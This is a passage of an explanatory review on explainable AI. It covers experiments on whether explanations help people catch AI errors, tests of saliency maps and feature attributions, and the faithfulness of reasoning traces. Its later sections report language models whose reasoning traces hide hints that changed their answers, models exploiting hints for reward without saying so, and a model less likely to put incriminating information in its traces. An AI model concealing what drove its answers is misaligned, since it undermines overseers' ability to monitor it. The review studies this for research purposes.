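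Accuracy also doesn't reflect how much harm different mistakes cause. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in fields such as radiology or bail decisions, a rare error can be extremely harmful. A person who slightly lowers average accuracy might therefore still be worth involving if she catches the AI's worst errors. The same could be true of an explanation that slightly lowers accuracy but prevents missed cases of sepsis.

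A gain in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that people got better at judging the AI's advice. They may just have followed a fairly accurate AI more often, like the clinician with the persuasive explanation. Haag could not test whether the gains depended on how accurate the AI was, so some of the 0.09 gain may come from persuasion. Explanations can also change people's decisions without changing their average accuracy. For example, an explanation might lead a clinician to accept five more right recommendations and five more wrong ones, which would leave her total number of correct decisions the same.

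## Do explanations help people notice when the AI is wrong?

Accuracy can rise without people getting better at catching an AI's mistakes, so researchers also have to count separately how often people follow the AI's advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

In section 3.8.1 of their manifesto, Longo and colleagues describe two ways in which an explanation can leave people worse off. If the AI's advice is right but the explanation looks faulty, irrelevant or unclear, the user may reject good advice. If the advice is wrong but the explanation is persuasive, the user may accept it, which they consider perhaps even worse. They call this the "white-box paradox". Suppose a sepsis alarm comes with a list of reasons headed by the patient's room number. A clinician who dismisses the list as nonsense may miss a real infection. A list headed by high lactate, on the other hand, could persuade her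 to treat for sepsis when the patient is bleeding internally. (People can also mislead on purpose, as when an employer hides a discriminatory hiring model behind plausible reasons.)

Early experiments supported the worry about persuasion. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI, whether it was right or wrong.

### Doctors with good and bad explanations

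Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, who coined the term "white-box paradox", tested whether doctors can tell a good explanation from a bad one in *Painting the black box white* (2022). They asked 44 cardiology residents and specialists in Siena to diagnose 20 heart traces with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The doctors saw the AI's diagnosis, then a written explanation, and could change their own diagnosis. A cardiologist had written the explanations and made eight of them wrong or partly irrelevant.

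Doctors changed their diagnosis more often when the explanation was correct than when it was wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also did not rate the correct explanations significantly higher. The effect on diagnoses was of medium size, and with only 44 doctors, the experiment could have missed a real difference. The comparison is also uneven, because all eight bad explanations were for the harder traces. Still, the experiment offers little evidence that cardiologists recognize a bad explanation of a heart trace. The residents, who had the least experience, trusted AI significantly more at the end of the experiment than at the start, while the specialists' trust did not change significantly.

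In a larger experiment, *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with an AI. They saw one of three types of explanation for some images and none for others. Explanations did harm when their quality didn't match the quality of the advice. People did worse when the AI was right but the explanation contained a lot of false information, and correct explanations misled them into agreeing with the AI when it was wrong.

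Better explanations won't necessarily help people notice when the AI is wrong. An explanation might accurately describe a shadow at the base of the left lung even though the AI is wrong about its cause. A clinician can use the quality of an explanation as a clue to the quality of the advice only if bad explanations tend to come with bad advice. If a developer improves all the explanations equally, including those for wrong answers, the clinician loses that clue.

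Explanations can also make doctors more accurate overall while making them worse at catching the AI's errors. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) compared two groups of radiologists looking for lung lesions, one with an AI that explained its predictions and one with an AI that did not. Balanced accuracy, the average of a radiologist's accuracy on images with lesions and on images without them, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. Radiologists who got explanations followed more of the AI's correct predictions (82.1% versus 72.4%) but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% versus 57.7%).

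Acceptance of right predictions rose by about 10 percentage points and acceptance of wrong ones by about 7. The radiologists became slightly better at telling the two apart, but mostly they became more likely to accept the AI's predictions, right or wrong. That helps when the AI is usually right, and a hospital might reasonably want it, but it gives little reason to expect the radiologists to protect patients from the AI's mistakes.

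In a more recent trial, clinicians' rejection of correct AI advice caused a larger net loss of accuracy than their acceptance of wrong advice. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes the trial, which appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty expert radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each examined 50 head scans for bleeding. They worked without AI, with AI predictions alone, and with predictions plus annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was right in 80% of cases.

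With correct, annotated advice, the odds of a right diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. A doctor who is right on 80% of scans unaided would be right on about 88% with this advice. This benefit combines the effects of the prediction and the annotation. It also covers only cases in which the AI was right, so we can't tell from it whether annotations help doctors catch the AI's errors.

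The finding about rejected advice depends partly on the study's design. Because the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, doctors had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. With a less accurate tool, accepting bad advice might well have been the bigger problem.

### Reasoning that persuades

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether seeing a language model's reasoning helps people make better use of something they know and the AI doesn't. The nurse who knows that a patient took paracetamol an hour ago is in this position.

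The researchers asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, both the participant and the AI had ratings for education and experience. For another 20, the participant also had a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others in the formula that determined the right answer. They told participants that the AI didn't have this rating. Participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again, and they earned money for each correct decision. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, while the others saw a brief or a long version of its reasoning.

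Once people had the extra rating, they agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without its reasoning, 81.3% with the brief version and 81.7% with the long one. They had good grounds to overrule the AI more often, but seeing its reasoning made them less likely to do so. The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning.

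This harm is modest, and its size is a little uncertain. Reasoning slightly improved accuracy on the first 20 candidates, when people knew nothing that the AI didn't, so part of the smaller gain may come from a higher starting point. But the result on agreement is harder to explain away. Participants had already made their own decision and knew exactly what the AI was missing, yet a few paragraphs of reasoning that couldn't mention personality fit still moved some of them towards the AI's answer.

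iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a study of people who screened entries to a social impact competition on the MIT Solve platform. A language model's recommendations improved their decisions. When the model added a written explanation, they followed the recommendations more often, but their decisions didn't improve. They also became less likely to challenge the AI when it was wrong.

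### Sources, evidence and contradictions

People seem to catch more errors when they can check the answer against something other than the AI's own argument. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each person answered eight questions with help from an imaginary language model called Theta, which was wrong on half of them. Some of Theta's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

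| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the results for right and wrong answers. Without any help, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations led people to accept both kinds of answer more often. Only sources without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers while clearly lowering acceptance of wrong ones, which is what a good explanation is supposed to do. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that reduction, raising acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%.

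Yet most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link to a source. When Theta was wrong and people did click, they gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may reflect how careful they were. Even when they clicked, people gave the wrong answer to nearly two-thirds of the questions Theta got wrong, though the sources were mostly accurate.

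Explanations helped when they contradicted themselves. In one example, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, so people could see the mistake by comparing the two numbers. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the explanation for a wrong answer was inconsistent, and 16.7% when it was consistent. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so the gap could partly reflect differences between the questions. Training the model to write more coherent explanations might remove one of the few useful warnings without making the answers more accurate.

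Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking easier by putting the evidence on the same screen as the AI's answer in *Show me the evidence*. They had 208 people judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. People could open two documents the AI had based its verdict on, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no explanation.

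This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Overall, participants used 73.4% of the AI's right verdicts and 35.7% of its wrong ones. They used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% with an explanation of uncertainty and 35.5% with neither, but these differences were not statistically significant.

Warren and colleagues conclude that evidence lets people judge an AI successfully whatever kind of explanation they get. That may be true, but everyone in their experiment had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. The figures also aren't comparable with those from Theta's questions, since deciding to do more research is much easier than committing to the opposite answer. Explanations did partly replace reading the evidence. In the group without explanations, 83% of people opened all the evidence,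 compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had accepted a mistake. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that their average confidence on a seven-point scale was about 5.8 when the AI was right and 5.7 when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no difference to their confidence.

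Explanations that people can check may make an AI seem less reliable. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) compared chatbot answers that came with citations, with code or with no explanation. People who saw citations judged the chatbot's wrong statements less accurate than the other two groups did. They also rated the chatbot significantly less reliable than people who saw code did, probably because they noticed more of its errors.

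### Showing how reliable the AI is instead

An alternative to explaining an answer is telling people how likely it is to be right. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared the two on visual puzzles, in which people choose one of eight shapes to complete a pattern. In their main experiment with these puzzles, each group of 20 people did ten puzzles with an AI that was right on six. When the AI was wrong, people who read a language model's fluent explanation found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the probability the AI gave to each option.

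This is weaker evidence for showing a number rather than an argument than it first appears. Cohen and colleagues first released the paper in April 2026, and in their November revision they report no significant difference in recovery across the conditions (p = 0.055). Each percentage comes from only 80 wrong answers, so the comparison is between 13 recoveries and 30.

The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, and the probabilities came from DCNet, a smaller network trained on puzzles of this kind. To keep the accuracy of both at 60%, the researchers chose a separate set of ten puzzles for each. This created a more serious problem, which the revision also describes. People who read explanations saw different AI mistakes on different puzzles from people who saw probabilities, and the mistakes they saw may have been harder to correct. Even someone who notices an error and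 rejects the AI's answer still has to find the right one among seven others.

A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids some of these problems by following the same people from one step to the next. Twenty-seven people answered a puzzle, saw the AI's answer and could revise their own, then saw an explanation and could revise again. When they had first disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.67% both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. The explanations raised people's confidence without making them more accurate. The sample is small, but the results show no sign that explanations helped people see which answers were wrong.

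Cohen and colleagues also calculated how well people would have done if a program had decided when to ask them. The program would accept the AI's answer if its most likely option led the next by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise keep the person's answer. This rule was more accurate on the puzzles than anything else they compared. But the calculation used the answers of only the 20 people who had seen probabilities, and nobody has worked under the rule. It would also accept every confident mistake, which is a serious drawback if the AI is most confident about the patients it misreads.

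Probabilities help only if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A further experiment used logic questions from the American law school admission test. The language model often gave its answer a very high probability whether or not the answer was right. People who saw these probabilities were right 47.0% of the time, about the same as people who saw only the model's answers (48.5%).

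People may believe an AI's confidence percentages even when they don't indicate how likely it is to be right. Warren and colleagues chose claims on which the AI was wrong just as often when it was fairly certain as when it wasn't, yet participants used 62.6% of the more certain verdicts and 46.5% of the less certain ones. A percentage can therefore mislead people much as a fluent explanation does.

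*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but didn't make their decisions more accurate. If a sepsis tool gives a group of patients a 70% risk and 70% of them develop sepsis, the score is accurate, but the clinician still can't tell in advance which patients are in the other 30%.

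### Arguments for and against

Longo and colleagues suggest a different remedy for the white-box paradox. An AI could offer reasons for several answers, including opposing ones, instead of presenting one answer as the truth and explaining it. The user would then decide between them, like a judge who hears both sides. They also think a system could sometimes withhold explanations in cases where they are likely to do harm, but someone would first have to identify those cases.

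Palod and colleagues tested arguments for and against an answer on 125 high school graduates, split into five groups of 25. Participants judged whether a language model had correctly solved maths, physics and chemistry problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong.

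| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

People who read arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support "only". The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was just as large with a full reasoning trace. Even the one-sided argument widened it, because it raised acceptance of right answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones.

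The results are also too uncertain to rank the formats. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance. At most, we can say that arguments against an answer probably made people somewhat more critical without making them reject everything. This fits Srinivasan and Thomason's finding that counter-explanations reduced acceptance of wrong advice when people's trust was high.

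One result in this experiment casts doubt on judging explanations by asking users whether they help. People called 56.5% of the full reasoning traces helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 86.7% of the answers that came with those traces, but judged only 55.8% of them correctly. When they called a trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time. Confusing traces may have been a sign that something had gone wrong, and people's doubts were often justified.

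Cohen and colleagues' experiment with law school questions produced the most encouraging result for written explanations. Eighty people answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which answered six of them correctly.

| What came with the answer | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
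| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people both accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones. People who read them were the only group to do better than the AI alone, which answered 60% of the questions correctly. Fluent explanations therefore don't always hide mistakes, although these readers still missed more than half of the AI's errors.

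Cohen and colleagues think the explanations worked because the explanations and the questions were both in words. People can compare a written argument directly with a written question, but to use a written explanation of a visual puzzle, they have to turn the sentences back into shapes. Another possible reason is that the researchers had asked the model to briefly explain every option, so people may have noticed when its reason for rejecting the right option was weak. This can't fully explain the result, because the experts' explanations also covered the other options and helped much less. An experiment that gave some people reasons for every option, and others only the reason for the AI's choice, would help show how much the extra reasons matter.

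### What the explanations that helped had in common

The best-supported difference between cases where explanations helped and cases where they didn't is whether people could check the answer. Sources, citations and an obvious contradiction gave them something to compare it with, which is consistent with Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability. Law school questions had the whole problem on the page, so readers could check each step of an argument against it. Checking still took effort, and many people didn't do it unless the evidence was right in front of them.

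Whether explanations help also depends on what users already know. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew the answer to a problem did best without any explanation, correctly judging 80.0% of the AI's answers, compared with 61.5% when they saw arguments for and against. People who thought they might solve the problem with more time did much better with arguments for and against (64.0%) than with the answer alone (47.4%). Among people who couldn't solve it, the arguments raised accuracy from 46.7% to 56.7%, and a full trace helped slightly more. These subgroups are small, and people weren't always right about what they knew. But the pattern makes sense, since someone who already knows the answer has little to gain from an argument about it and may be distracted by it.

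Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment shows that people can have the right knowledge and still give it too little weight. The AI's reasoning covered education and experience at length but left out a rating that only the participant knew. An explanation might do less harm if it began with what the AI had no information about, so that a clinician read "no data on recent medicines" before she read about the patient's temperature. But Chen and colleagues warned participants about the missing rating before the second set of candidates, so a warning alone may not be enough. They suggest testing systems that ask people what they know before giving a final recommendation.

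The case for showing opposing reasons is the weakest of these, because it rests on a few small experiments. But showing them has an advantage in medicine, where a clinician often can't check the AI's answer directly. If the AI suggests sepsis, for example, blood cultures may take days. But if the tool also listed internal bleeding as a possible cause of the patient's high lactate, the clinician would know to check for bleeding, which she can do at once.

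## Does the explanation report what the model did?

An explanation can help someone judge an answer without describing how the model reached it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it describes the reasoning behind the model's output.

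The earlier patient's sepsis alarm sounded because she was in intensive care, but the explanation could list her fever and high lactate instead. The clinician would find that list just as convincing even if the tool had ignored fever and lactate. Her trust therefore doesn't depend on how well the tool works, which makes it unwarranted in Jacovi and Miller's terms. It looks justified because the patient does have sepsis, and the clinician will carry it over to the next patient.

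Nobody can spot an unfaithful explanation by reading it. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to do that wouldn't need the explanation. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to help users make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, because meaningful words would indicate a right answer, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Researchers therefore have to test explanations against the model.

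### Removing the inputs that the explanation ranks highest

A simple test is to remove the inputs the explanation ranks highest and run the model again. If those inputs mattered, the output should change. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures that generalise this test. *Comprehensiveness* is how much the output changes without the top inputs, and *sufficiency* is how well the top inputs reproduce the output on their own.

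The test can go wrong even with a simple model. A hypothetical sepsis tool estimates a 10% risk when all readings are normal. It adds 50 percentage points if heart rate, breathing rate or both are high, and 20 points if lactate is high. For a patient with all three high, it estimates 80%. SHAP compares her with a patient whose readings are normal, and attributes 25 points to heart rate, 25 to breathing rate and 20 to lactate.

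If a tester keeps her high heart rate and makes the other two readings normal, the tool still estimates a 60% risk, so it does respond to heart rate. But if the tester makes only her heart rate normal, the estimate stays at 80%, because fast breathing alone still adds the 50 points. This second test makes the explanation appear to have failed.

The removal test assumes that each input contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption but don't endorse it. Replacing heart rate and breathing rate together lowers the risk to 30%, the result the tester was looking for. But with forty inputs, nobody knows in advance which ones to remove together.

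### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested *saliency maps*, which are feature attributions for images that highlight the pixels that mattered to the output. They made maps for a trained image classifier, then replaced its weights, the numbers it had learned, with random ones. They did this layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and made new maps as they went. If a map describes what the network learned, randomizing the weights should change it a great deal.

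Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed when the researchers randomised the network. Maps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same even after the whole network had been randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in any picture without using the classifier. With integrated gradients, a bird's outline remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it.

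In another test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the labels. Guided Backprop still highlighted plausible parts of the pictures. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanations for a network trained on them stayed the same, they couldn't be explaining how a scan relates to the right diagnosis.

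This is close to Jacovi and Miller's test for warranted trust, in which researchers make the model worse and see whether people trust it less. If a radiologist trusted a model because its map neatly outlined a lung, and the same outline appeared after the scrambling, the radiologist would have no reason to trust the model less.

A method that fails the test on one task may pass it on another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that Guided Backprop passed when images contained several objects and only one determined the label. If a picture contains only a bird, even a poor map will probably highlight the bird, so the images in the original test may have made it hard to tell good maps from bad ones. Such disputes are difficult to settle because nobody knows what the correct map would look like.

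### Using two methods on the same patient

Researchers can also apply different explanation methods to the same model and case. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found that leading methods often disagree, across various models and kinds of data. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them.

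LIME and SHAP can give conflicting explanations even of the tool with three inputs, depending on their settings. LIME makes its altered copies here by replacing high readings with normal ones, and its result depends on how much weight it gives the closest copies. SHAP's result depends on the choice of reference patient.

| Method and setting | Heart rate | Breathing rate | Lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
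| SHAP, reference patient has normal readings | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| SHAP, reference patient already breathes fast | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| LIME, all copies count equally | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| LIME, only the closest copies count | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The closest copies differ from the patient in just one reading. Changing only her heart rate or only her breathing rate doesn't change the risk, so LIME gives both zero importance and ranks lactate first. Counting all copies equally brings LIME's result into line with SHAP's. SHAP's result changes if the reference patient already breathes fast, because the risk tool has then added the 50 points before the comparison starts.

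All of these numbers are correct. The zeros show what happens when one reading changes, and the 25s divide the whole rise in risk among the readings. Disagreement between methods therefore doesn't prove that either is unfaithful. But a clinician who reads only "main reason: lactate" can't tell which of these the software calculated, and a vendor can try several settings and pick the reasons it likes best. Longo and colleagues warn more generally that people can manipulate explanations to hide what a model uses.

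Jacovi and Goldberg expect that critics will always find cases in which an explanation method is unfaithful, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. A hospital might learn, for example, that the explanations are faithful for most adults but much less so for newborns. Jacovi and Goldberg would apply the same tests to models that developers call inherently interpretable. A short rule list passes easily because it is the whole computation. Researchers have also called neural networks interpretable because of their attention weights, which show how strongly a network weights each word, but later work cast doubt on whether those weights are faithful.

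### The hint test for reasoning traces

The effects of removing steps from a reasoning trace are harder to interpret than the effects of removing inputs. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". The model may have had several ways to reach the answer. An edited trace can also be so unlike the model's own writing that the model behaves oddly for that reason alone.

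Many researchers use a *hint test* instead. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, carried it out in four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

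If the hint caused the switch and the trace gives only other reasons, the trace has left out something that determined the answer.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They arranged the prompts so that the right answer to every sample question was in the same position. The models often chose that position for the new question too, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the traces contained detailed reasons for the wrong answers but no mention of the pattern. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases in which models used a hint but wrote that they saw none.

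In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested models trained to reason at length before answering. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer, so a long, careful-looking trace was not a sign of faithfulness. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

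Many developers rely on traces anyway. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on step-by-step reasoning from April 2024 to June 2025, and checked those in high-stakes fields more closely. In 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI, the method or the safety argument depended on the trace accurately describing the model's reasoning.

### Measurements from 2026

Young gave 498 questions to 12 open-weight models, and hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of reasoning traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

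DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its result in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judges applied different criteria. The choice of judge alone can change the score substantially. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the trace relied on the hint. A second method searched for keywords first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

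| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| You chose C in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes the answer is C | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists C as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects C | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got C from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

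The problem is clearest when the hint is an expert's opinion. Nearly every trace mentioned the expert in some form, but Claude classified only about half as treating the opinion as a reason for the answer. This matters in hospitals, where a senior doctor's opinion is a common hint. A trace might note that the consultant suspects sepsis, then discuss the lactate reading, without making clear that the consultant's view determined the answer.

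People who see only the final answer may learn even less. A rough keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests the models suppress the information, but an answer may also leave it out because it is short.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used a stricter standard, counting a trace only if it recorded a decision to act on the cue. They gave 15 models with public weights evidence of a user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether the answers followed those preferences. Each model sometimes read a plain summary of the preference and sometimes had to infer it from material such as emails or notes. The evidence came either in the user's message or through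 a tool, such as a file lookup.

On all 15 models, traces recorded the decision less often when the model had to infer the preference, and less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. With tools, the share of all cases in which the answer followed the preference but the trace didn't record it was 3 to 21 percentage points higher. Telling models to name their sources narrowed this gap on seven models and widened it on four. On some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the traces got worse when the evidence was in the user's message.

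Gema and colleagues didn't test medical cues. If the pattern holds for such cues, a trace is least likely to reveal an influence from the patient's file, which the doctor may not have read.

The leading commercial models are harder to assess. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about their models' traces. Anthropic's recent system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, still record unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. Google DeepMind doesn't regularly report on faithfulness in its safety reports. OpenAI's results suggest that GPT-6 Astra's traces are less faithful in some situations than an earlier model's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating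 information in its traces.

No developer reports all the tests that Davies and Bearman recommend. Besides hint tests, they recommend altering traces to see whether the answer depends on them, and rewording the traces to see whether the exact wording carries hidden information. Without shared tests, readers can't tell from the published results which company's traces are the most faithful.

### What a hint test can miss

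A low score shows that traces leave out something important, but a high score shows only that they mention the hint. Barez and colleagues cite a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the sum with a more exact calculation. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A hint test would not have caught this mismatch, because there was no hint to mention.

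The test may also be too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Every trace leaves things out, and one that omits the hint may still accurately describe other steps the answer depended on. Whether the omission matters depends on the reader's purpose. A doctor checking the arithmetic in a drug dose may not need to know about the hint, but a hospital checking whether the model defers to senior staff would need to know.

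Some researchers expect traces to be more faithful on hard problems, because the model can't reach the answer without writing out the steps. That is a good reason to test each task separately. But this argument becomes less reassuring as models improve. Davies and Bearman report that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without a trace than earlier models could.

### Explanations that could turn out to be false

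A wrong explanation can lead people to blame the wrong party. If a tool raises a false alarm because of the patient's ward but its explanation lists a high lactate reading, the hospital may blame the laboratory. Longo and colleagues complain in section 3.8.2 of their manifesto that nobody has settled when an explanation counts as incorrect. Until someone does, it is hard to hold developers responsible for the accuracy of their explanations.

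The manifesto proposes applying the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that a scientific claim must be *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong. Researchers would treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it by experiment. The manifesto leaves open what should count as the truth in such tests and how to rank several plausible explanations.

"Heart rate was an important factor in this alarm" isn't falsifiable, because a vendor could defend it whatever a test showed. For the tool with three inputs, a falsifiable version would be "If heart rate and breathing rate were normal and lactate unchanged, the risk would fall from 80% to 30%." The hospital can test this by entering those readings. If the tool still gives 70%, the explanation was false and the vendor is accountable for it. SHAP's figure of 25 points for heart rate is also falsifiable, but only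 if the vendor states the reference patient, because a different reference patient gives a figure of zero.

A trace needs a similar commitment. Suppose a language model reads a patient's notes and concludes that sepsis is likely, citing a temperature of 38.9°C, rising lactate and recent surgery. The notes also include a line recording that a consultant suspects sepsis, but the trace doesn't mention it. If the trace is a complete account of what mattered, deleting that line should make little difference. Because the model's answers vary, the hospital could run it 100 times with the line and 100 times without. If the model concludes that sepsis is likely in 90 runs with the line and only 50 without it, the trace left out a major influence.

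If the results barely differ, the trace has passed one test, but another line might still have affected the conclusion. A developer could promise more broadly that deleting a line the trace doesn't mention will change the conclusion in, say, fewer than 5% of cases. The hospital could check this on a random sample of patients and lines.

### When an unfaithful explanation still helps

Barez and colleagues consider the objection that explanations can be useful without being faithful. In their example, a model copies its diagnosis from similar cases in its training data but justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can still use the textbook reasons to check the diagnosis.

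The reply works when the user can check the explanation's claims without relying on the model, and when those claims, if true, are enough to support the answer. Fok and Weld's example is a path through a maze. A fever and a high lactate reading support a sepsis diagnosis much less firmly, even after the doctor has confirmed both in the chart. A model can cite true facts that favour a wrong diagnosis, so the doctor also has to look for what it left out.

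This defence is much weaker for feature attributions. The doctor can check a trace's claims about the patient in the chart, while "Lactate added 20 points" is a claim about the tool. If that claim is false, she can still check the lactate reading, but she has learned nothing about why the alarm sounded.

The defence also applies only to the decision at hand. Barez and colleagues warn that reasonable-sounding explanations can lead people to trust a model too much and can hide systematic errors. The model that copies diagnoses may do well until it is used on a patient unlike any in its training data, and the hospital would get no warning from its textbook reasons. People who want to contest a decision also need the real reason. The loan applicant, for example, could have her phone bill corrected and still be refused because she moved house.

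## The open problems in the XAI 2.0 manifesto

In October 2023, Longo and 18 colleagues released a manifesto listing 27 open problems in XAI, including the question of when an explanation counts as incorrect. The researchers came from computer science, philosophy, psychology, law and human-computer interaction. They thought specialists were each looking at XAI too narrowly, from within one discipline, and wanted a shared research agenda. They describe pooling their expertise but mention no vote or survey, so the list is a collection of informed opinions.

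The journal *Information Fusion* published the manifesto in 2024. Longo and colleagues count 28 problems in the abstract of that version, still in nine categories. The table lists the 27 problems in the preprint.

| Category | Open problems |
|---|---|
| New types of AI | Explaining generative and large language models; explaining models that learn concepts |
| Current methods | Improving feature attribution; removing artefacts from the images or other examples that some methods generate as explanations; making explanations robust to small changes |
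| Evaluation | Testing explanations with people; creating an evaluation framework; overcoming the limits of human studies |
| Terms and ideas | Defining the main terms; relating XAI to trustworthiness; finding a useful account of understanding |
| Many dimensions | Creating multi-faceted explanations; enabling interdisciplinary work |
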